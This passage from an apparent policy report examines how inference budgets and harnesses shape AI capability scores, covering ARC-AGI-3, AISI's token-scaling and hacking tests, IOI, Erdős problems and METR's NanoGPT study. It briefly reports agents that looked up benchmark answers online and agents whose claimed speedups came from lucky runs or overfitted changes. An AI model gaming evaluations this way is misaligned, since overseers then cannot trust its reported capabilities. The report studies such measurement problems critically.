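ARC Prize also suggests a comparison based on the energy the brain uses. Assuming 20 watts and ordinary electricity prices, it estimates that this energy costs about 0.6 cents for a whole session. That figure is comparable to the cost of the electricity an AI system uses, but not to a model's retail price, which also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit. For a halt trigger about replacing human labour, the wage is the relevant figure, because nobody can hire a person for the price of the energy.

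### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize still plots cost but changed what the score measures. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few controls but no instructions, so it must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The semi-private set contains 55 games, each divided into levels. The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the player took compared with a human baseline.

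An action is a move that the player submits to the game. To set the baseline for each level, ARC Prize gave each game to about ten people who had never seen it, ranked those who completed the level by their number of actions, and used the median person's count. If an even number of people completed the level, it used the higher of the two middle counts. It had originally used the second-best person's count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lucky early choice could then influence the scores too much.

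If h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took, the score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level with a human baseline of 10 actions. An AI that takes 10 actions scores 100%. If it takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%, and if it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels are harder and count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An AI that scored 25% on the fourth level would add 4/15 × 25%, or about 6.7 percentage points, to its score for the game. Matching the human baseline on that level would add 26.7 points.

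An AI can score above 100% on a level by using fewer actions than the baseline. The documentation and the paper's text both set the maximum at 115%, but the paper's equation caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow about 132%. The discrepancy affects only how far a very efficient level can make up for an inefficient one, since the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

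Squaring makes the score fall quickly as the number of actions grows, so a player that moves at random will score close to zero even if it eventually wins. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a run when the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because testing a leading model could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The cutoff has little effect on scores, since a level completed at exactly that limit would earn only 4%.

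The measure works well for tasks where each attempt is expensive or risky, such as laboratory experiments or surgery. But it doesn't count what a system does between moves, so it penalises search only when the search takes place in the game. A system can build its own model of a game, try thousands of moves in that model, and submit only the sequence that works.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a separate experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict patrol movements. The human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools and leaves them out of its controlled comparison with people.

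### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In the controlled tests, Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface. The model can keep notes it writes to itself, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning and compresses long histories, using features that the developer designed for its own model.

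ARC Prize started reporting both after a dispute with OpenAI in July 2026. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that agents do best when they can remember what they have done. ARC Prize replied that comparing developers fairly required a standard setup.

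It then tested Astra on both harnesses at six reasoning settings. The costs in the table are for a complete run of the semi-private set.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
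| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, the maximum reasoning setting scored highest and cost the least, probably because a model that thinks less wastes more moves, and each move requires another paid request. The harness mattered more than either the reasoning setting or the budget. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning turned off on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points. A treaty that fixed the budget but not the harness could therefore still allow either result.

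The Standard harness treats all models alike, which helps when comparing models from different developers. The Provider Adapter score is more informative for a halt trigger, since anyone who wanted to use Astra's full abilities would turn these features on. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so preserving the model's reasoning arguably brings the test closer to the human conditions.

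All 12 runs cost more than $10,000. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each semi-private run to that amount, and its leaderboard is supposed to show only systems below it, but ARC Prize published the results anyway. If it had enforced the limit, it would not have published the clearest evidence so far of an AI system matching people on this test.

On the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But it cost more per game than people did, at about $342 for the 99.9% run and about $475 for the 62.7% run. ARC Prize calculates that it paid people $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, based on a $115 fee and an average of nine games per session.

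However, people completed only 145 of 342 attempts on the 25 public games. At that success rate, the fee comes to about $30 per completed game, or $35 with the $5 bonus. Success rates on the semi-private games may differ, but Astra at 99.9% probably cost around ten times as much as people per completed game. It would fail a strict human-budget rule on cost, even though it learned the games in fewer moves.

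Other models have since reached similar scores. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not include the harness or cost of these runs. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches Astra's score on the Provider Adapter, so the newer scores may also come from that harness. Without the costs, it is unclear whether any of these models can complete the games for the amount ARC Prize paid people.

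## The case for counting any amount of inference compute

GPT-6 Astra probably cost about ten times as much as people for each ARC-AGI-3 game it completed. Under the any-budget rule, the domain still counts because Astra matched people at the games. The rule suits an agreement whose parties worry about what the richest user could do with a model. Governments and large companies can pay far more than a human wage for a result they badly want, and an AI developer can run a model on its own chips without paying the retail price.

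Comparing an AI system's cost with a wage also assumes that the buyer pays again for each piece of work. That is true of answering customers' letters, but anyone who has a proof, a chemical recipe or a program that breaks into a certain type of server can copy it for almost nothing. If one success is enough, as in the earlier example of the power grid attack, a price a hundred times the human cost may only delay the harm until somebody pays it.

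Another argument is that a score shows only what the model had achieved when the tester stopped it. If the score was still rising, it is a lower bound on what the model can do, according to *More compute, more capability* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models. If the parties to an agreement mistake a lower bound for the model's real level, they will start a halt too late. A supporter of the any-budget rule can argue that halting too late is worse than halting unnecessarily, because the parties can lift an unnecessary halt but may be unable to reverse the damage from a late one.

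### What larger budgets added in AISI's study

McFadyen and colleagues tested 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026. They used seven benchmarks, though only two models took all seven. In the main experiment, six models attempted five benchmarks: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. In TerminalBench, an agent does jobs by typing commands into a computer. SWE-Bench Pro tasks require changes to real software projects, and HealthBench consists of medical conversations that a grader scores against physicians' criteria. The other two benchmarks test hacking, and AISI had already collected those results under similar conditions.

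The token limits ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on one of the hacking tests. In the main experiment, each model had five runs at each task with feedback on its answers and five without. Long runs relied on context compaction, which summarises older text. After each submission, the harness prompted the model to refine its answer or try something quite different. A run stopped early if a separate model classified at least three submissions in a row as having the same meaning. Runs with feedback also stopped at the first fully correct answer.

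The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual published limit and the study's limit. Gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which has its own scale. The ± figures appear to show the spread between models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit, tokens | Limit in the study | Gain, all runs | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.9 ± 10.1 | 11.4 ± 12.8 |
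| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 15.5 ± 12.3 | 8.3 ± 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 1.3 ± 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was nearly 12 points, but gains varied so much that some models must have gained very little. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain because it is based on 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is between one and two more problems solved.

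The gains on the two software benchmarks are smaller than the rise of about 25% that AISI's own summary reports for software engineering between 1 million and 10 million tokens, mainly because they are measured from a higher starting point. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro already allow up to about 16 million tokens, so most of the improvement happens before the usual limit, and a tester who stopped at 1 million would miss it.

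AISI also says that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. The detailed results show this clearly for FrontierMath, TerminalBench and one of the hacking tests, where newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. Release date made little difference on the other three benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues compared this way. Where the pattern holds, a token budget that was generous for last year's models will understate the abilities of this year's models by more, even on the same test.

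### From two hours to 14 on hacking tasks

The larger effects are in cybersecurity. AISI's capture-the-flag suite has 71 tasks in which the agent must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks.

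AISI converts these success rates into a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The larger budget also made progress appear faster. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* puts the horizon's doubling time at 40 to 50 days on the larger budget and 67 to 91 days on the smaller one. These figures cover a narrow set of hacking tasks, so we can't extend them to "most domains".

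A fixed limit affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI compared the cheapest successful run on each of 289 software and hacking tasks with the time a skilled person would need. Its rough guide is that an agent uses thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. If its fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 describes tokens as a function of human time, token use would grow more slowly than that, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact rate.

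The second hacking test, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack on a company's network. Its 32 steps run from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Every model that completed the attack used at least 30 million tokens, so all of them would have failed under a limit of 10 million.

These results support large token budgets, but they don't necessarily favour the any-budget rule over the human-budget rule. In AISI's earlier capture-the-flag tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $100 an hour, an expert would charge $1,400 for 14 hours of work. Newer models may cost more per token, but a tester limited to what the expert would charge could probably still afford the larger budget. The o3-preview run, which cost thousands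 of dollars per puzzle, is a better example of a score that only the any-budget rule would count.

### Why scores stop rising

If every curve kept rising, the any-budget rule would eventually count every domain. Many of them flatten. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope at the end of each curve by comparing the score y at the token limit C with the score at half that limit:

g = [y(C) − y(C/2)] / log₁₀ 2

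The result, g, is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a curve counted as flat if g was below 1. A model that rose from 60% to 61% over the last doubling of tokens would have g = 1/0.301, or about 3.3, so it would still be improving. To count as flat, it would have to gain less than about 0.3 points over that doubling.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On The Last Ones, two of the five models had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low level, while Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. AISI had found that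 an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

Models often stop improving because they stop producing new answers. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer, long before it had used all its tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs used the whole token budget, which is consistent with scores still rising there.

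Using the same number of tokens differently can raise scores past such a plateau. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, the average rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where a middling score counted as success, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. But on FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A flat curve is therefore evidence about only one way of using the model, and a tester would need to try others before concluding that more money could not help.

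Part of the HealthBench gain may come from grading errors. The grading model scored 17% of answers much too high and 18% much too low, compared with two stronger models that agreed with each other. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average. That is less convincing when only the best of ten runs counts, because one inflated score can turn a failure into a success, and a score that is too low on another run can't reverse that.

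How much extra compute helps also depends on the kind of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, reports that success at attacking rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models came close to their best performance at defence within about 20 tool calls. AISI and Ord both suggest that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work.

More spending can also be wasteful before a curve goes flat. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI, divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as agents continue down paths that will never work. A company would normally stop spending near the lowest point. The any-budget rule also counts successes at much larger budgets, on the assumption that somebody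 may want the result enough to pay for the waste.

### Repeated attempts and recognising the right answer

Repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 300 give 95%. At $10 an attempt, 300 attempts cost $3,000. An earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If its success rate is 30%, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success and ten give 97%. These figures assume that attempts are independent,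 but on a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

The formula applies to a single task and can be very misleading when used with an average. If a model always solves one of a test's two tasks and never solves the other, its average success rate is 50%. With p = 0.5, the formula predicts a score of 97% after five attempts, but the actual score stays at 50% however many attempts the model makes.

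In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, recorded a modest gain from giving a model a second attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* in each of two runs. The two sets of solved problems only partly overlapped, so it solved eight in total.

P(k) is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, but the user still has to find the correct one. Someone who picks an answer at random has the same chance p of being right as with a single attempt, so the extra spending doesn't help. A majority vote helps only if the correct answer is the most common one. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful to a hacker, who can tell when an attack has worked, than to a patient who has ten different diagnoses and can't tell which is correct.

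In their main results, McFadyen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a run as successful if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models tended to keep correct answers. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

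Telling the model whether its answer is right helps it keep searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Software buyers can often get similar feedback by running tests. New scientific questions have no answer key, so the results without feedback better indicate what more spending can achieve there.

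Even a very accurate grader becomes unreliable if the model gets enough attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader wrongly accepted one of 2,186 incorrect answers, a rate of about 0.05%. By the same formula, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong answer is at most about 0.5% after 10 attempts and 5% after 100. After 10,000 independent wrong answers, that chance would be about 99%. A tester who allowed unlimited attempts could therefore record a pass on a question that the model never answered correctly.

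A long run may also amount to repeated attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates agents by comparing their best work at different budgets, using the Elo system from chess. The paper proves that keeping the best of many independent attempts raises the rating in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. After the first few context compactions, the agents it tested improved no faster than this logarithmic rate. For the any-budget rule, this means that more compute continues to help, but each equal gain in rating takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before.

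### o1-ioi and the gold-medal line

In 2024, whether an OpenAI system met a fixed human standard depended on how many answers it could submit. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with six problems and partial credit for subtasks. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). The system, o1-ioi, entered under the same conditions as the students, with ten hours to compete and up to 50 submissions per problem.

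According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1-ioi generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It also wrote 256 random test inputs, ran the candidates on them and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using the test results and a learned scoring function, and submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtasks.

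This method scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. Fifty candidates chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362.14 without any selection method, just above the gold threshold of about 360.

The higher limit probably required little extra inference, because o1-ioi had already generated thousands of candidates under the contest rules. The official judge now checked far more of them. Good programs were apparently already among the candidates, and the system lost about 149 points because it couldn't identify them. An any-budget rule that covers only compute would leave the limit of 50 submissions in place, so o1-ioi would fail. The comparison at 10,000 submissions is also unfair to the students, who set the gold threshold with 50 each and might have scored higher with more.

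Later systems reached the gold standard within the contest's limit. A version of OpenAI's o3 scored 395.64 on the 2024 problems with 50 submissions, which OpenAI selected from 1,024 samples as those that used the most inference compute. That improvement came from further training, which a halt could have prevented. In contrast, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, reached gold level on the 2025 problems when many programs were generated and the best were selected. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that another model scored 439.28 on those problems, enough for gold, with at most 2,000 generations, and could score 507.66 with up to 5,000.

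### GPT-6 Astra on unsolved mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which are still open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 of them that nobody had solved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program then checks the proof. Grading is therefore almost automatic, though the test may penalise a model that finds a correct argument but can't write it in Lean.

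Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then ran the same version of Astra again with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
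| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has this property, and its largest member doubles with each number added. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any such set is at least some fixed fraction of the largest member of the doubling set with as many numbers. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

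Its first solution came during the official run but cost $405, which was over budget. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. After correcting the costs, Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the $405 solution. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, Astra would have scored three out of 68 instead of two.

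The costs in the table total about $4,600, but Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts. Most of the rest went on failed attempts, including 172 at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Counting only the successful runs gives a cost of a few hundred dollars per solution. Dividing the whole amount by five gives about $44,000, and dividing the roughly $20,000 for the official run by two gives $10,000. Even $44,000 would pay for only 11 weeks of a mathematician's time at $100 an hour, and mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades. As with AISI's hacking tasks, the more expensive result may still cost no more than human work.

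Astra's results also show why the repeated-attempts formula fails when p is an average across problems. With p = 3%, the average score in the official run, the formula predicts a 95% chance of solving any given problem within 100 attempts. But Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time and never solved most of the others. Two to five failures are still only weak evidence that Astra can't solve a particular problem, because even with a 20% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about half the time.

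By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI published many of the solutions in a single release of more than 700 proofs. A 3% score under a $300 limit was therefore a poor guide to what a large company could achieve within weeks. The models, methods and budgets may all have differed from Epoch AI's, so the results don't show how much better Astra would have done with a larger budget alone.

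### When unlimited search makes a threshold trivial

Some tests become meaningless if a system can search without limit and find out when its answer is right. A multiple-choice question with four options takes at most four tries. McFadyen and colleagues left the multiple-choice questions out of Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

The problem is more general than guessing on exams. A simple program could list every possible Lean proof in order of length and check each one, so it would eventually find a proof of any statement that has one in Lean. Under a literal reading of the any-budget rule, this program would match mathematicians at proving theorems, although it contains no AI. It is useless in practice because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ different texts of 100 characters, far more than any computer could check.

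Supporters of the any-budget rule can avoid this result by counting only budgets that a government or large company could realistically afford, and by limiting feedback to what a real user would have. Repeated attempts would count for a hacker, who can see that an attack has worked, and for a mathematician, who can run a proof checker. Attempts checked against the answer key to Humanity's Last Exam would not count, because a real user wouldn't have the key. These limits rule out blind enumeration and still count Astra's more expensive proofs, but they replace "any amount" with a very large budget that somebody has to specify.

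An official tester would still struggle to show that a system fails. One success within the limits shows that the system can do a task, but a failure may mean only that the tester stopped too soon, and a few doubtful domains could decide whether the system outperforms humans in "most" of them. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Such predictions are risky when some curves flatten early and others are still rising at 50 million tokens. If the tester can't afford the expensive runs, the decision to halt would depend on a forecast.

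## The case for reporting scores across a range of budgets

A tester who applies either rule has to choose a budget, whether that is an expert's fee or the most a government could realistically spend. An evaluator who only wants to describe a system can avoid that choice by testing both the system and paid human workers at several budgets and publishing both score curves. An employer can then compare the scores at the price of a day's work, and a defence ministry can compare them at the highest budgets.

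### From leaderboards to score curves

The idea grew out of a complaint that developers can often raise an agent's accuracy on a leaderboard just by calling the model more often. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Agents That Matter* how much this had distorted results on HumanEval, a popular test of 164 programming problems. They re-ran three elaborate agents, which write a program, test it, and then debug it, reflect on the failure or explore alternatives, and compared them with much simpler methods. One of these methods called the model again, up to five times, whenever the program failed the example tests, with slightly more randomness each time.

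The crude method was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that evaluators must control for cost even if they don't care about it, because otherwise they can't tell whether a higher score comes from better design or more spending. They recommended plotting accuracy against cost and marking the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both. A frontier usually includes several systems, but a generality threshold is about whether a single system outperforms humans, so applying it requires a separate curve for each system.

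They also distinguished between buyers and researchers who compare models. Buyers need costs in dollars, but researchers have reason to avoid dollars because prices change and large developers may benefit from economies of scale. Their solution for buyers was to publish token counts alongside the dollar figures, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. This is useful in cases like o3-preview, where ARC Prize's cost estimates changed with the price but the token counts stayed the same.

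Even an accurate cost figure can mislead if people use the system differently than the testers did. NovelQA, a test of questions about novels, asks all its questions about a book at once. There, a method that looks up relevant passages cost half as much as one that reads the whole novel. When users asked one question at a time, the lookup method cost less than a twentieth as much and was about as accurate.

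*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. It plotted accuracy against both dollars and tokens. On a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Raising a model's reasoning effort lowered its accuracy in most cases, so a tester who tries only the most expensive setting may understate what a model can do. Some agents also looked up the benchmark's answers online, so evaluators have to check the runs behind every point on a curve.

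In his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown extends the argument to safety testing. He argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, because longer reasoning, better harnesses and groups of agents all raise scores when given more compute. He proposes plotting performance against compute, and wants AI developers' safety policies to account for realistic high-compute use.

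Curves also help separate the effect of training from the effect of a longer run. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference compute to reach the same score. This ratio varies by task, since larger models gain more from each token on long, hard tasks and smaller models gain more on easy ones. The largest budget worth testing has also grown over time, so evaluators would have to extend their curves for each generation of models.

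### Four ways to summarise the curves

A treaty body covering dozens of domains would want a few numbers for each one as well as a chart. METR's review of capability metrics describes about ten such metrics. The simplest is s_A(x̄), the score at a fixed budget x̄ that the tester picks. The invented agent from the opening section scores 70 at $10,000 and 80 at $100,000.

The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same money:

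X = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

"Sup" means the upper end of the set of budgets. For the invented curves, that is about $2,150, where they cross. Both sides score only about 63 there, so the horizon doesn't show what it costs the agent to reach the expert standard of 80.

The human-relative cost at a fixed score does. If s̄ is the target score, it divides the least a human must spend to reach s̄ by the least the agent must spend:

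x_H / x_A = s_H⁻¹(s̄) / s_A⁻¹(s̄)

At a score of 80, the expert's cost divided by the agent's is $10,000 / $100,000 = 0.1. A ratio above 1 means that the agent is cheaper. The cost condition in the human-budget rule requires a ratio of about 1 or more at the human standard. For the invented curves, the ratio depends heavily on the score.

| Target score | Agent's cost | Expert's cost | Human-relative cost |
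|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100 | $631 | 6.3 |
| 60 | $1,000 | $1,585 | 1.6 |
| 70 | $10,000 | $3,981 | 0.4 |
| 80 | $100,000 | $10,000 | 0.1 |

The agent costs one-sixth as much as the expert for mediocre work but ten times as much for expert-level work. Each additional 10 points multiplies the agent's cost relative to the expert's by about four.

Cost-of-pass suits tasks that have a right answer. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a model and a problem as

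v = C / R

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the model needs 1/R of them on average to get its first correct answer. At $10 an attempt and a 20% success rate, the cost-of-pass is $50.

Erol and colleagues also treat a human expert as one of the available options and take the cheapest option for each problem. With an expert as the fallback, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much as Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on two-digit addition. But o1 was cheaper on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, where the expected cost per problem was $2.85 with o1 available and $15.33 with the small model. Taking a majority vote among three or four answers can raise accuracy, but it did not lower the cost on any of the six datasets they tested. Spending more can therefore improve a score while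 making each correct answer more expensive.

### METR's NanoGPT study

METR introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026 and tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants must reach a fixed level of performance using eight H100 chips, but they can change the model's design and the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

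To draw the human curve, METR had to estimate what people's improvements had cost. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who reported about 142 hours of work on six records. Those records gave a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the hours behind each record from the code and related discussion. For the same six records, the model's total was about 37% too low. One estimate was around 7 hours for a change that had taken 40, mostly spent reading and experimenting. After correcting for this, METR settled on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The rate had stayed fairly stable as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line.

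Six models then worked alone, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds to train. They included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 chips for experiments. METR counted the cost of the model's tokens and the chips, and the chips made up 70–90% of the total in most runs.

The human figure covers only labour, around $3,600 for 24 hours of work. METR left out chips because the two contributors had each spent just $3,000 to $4,000 on them across all their records. They set 25 records between them, so chips cost about $240 to $320 per record. Including them would raise the human cost by less than a tenth.

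The agents' own scores overstated their progress. A training program's run time varies slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants (GPT-5.5 produced about 650) and keeps the fastest will keep some that were just lucky. When METR re-ran each apparent improvement more than 40 times, the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving them with horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

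The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but would have rejected others as too closely fitted to the exact performance target. The published horizons include the speedup from the changes the maintainer would have rejected.

The results also depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. METR recalculated the horizons for the two best models under three assumptions.

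| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the human cost tenfold multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 120, and GPT-5.5 is ahead at the lowest cost. The $14,400 figure is above the spending limit for a run, so it is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more with extra money.

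METR calls its human estimate highly uncertain and thinks it is probably too low. One contributor spent about 500 hours over a year thinking about and discussing ideas, and METR did not assign those hours to any record. Its estimate for everyone's work on all 82 records was about 1,650 hours. If human progress took more hours than METR estimated, the agents' horizons should be longer.

METR also believes its harness was inefficient, because the agents had constant access to the chips and ran many experiments they probably didn't need, but it doubts that a cheaper harness would change the horizons much. When an agent's curve is nearly flat where it meets the human line, the horizon is roughly the agent's speedup multiplied by the human rate. A speedup of 1.32% gives a horizon of 1.32 × $2,500 = $3,300, whether the agent achieved it for $500 or $3,000. This makes the estimate more robust, but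 it also means the horizon can stay the same when the agent's costs fall sixfold.

The starting point also matters. METR discarded earlier runs that began from a 2024 record because the models seemed to have information about later improvements. No model showed signs of this when starting from record 78, but that record already included some improvements made by AI, which may have left fewer for the agents to find.

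These horizons are probably out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra came out even later. The study also provides little evidence about people who work with AI, because every agent worked alone.

### Where each measure breaks down

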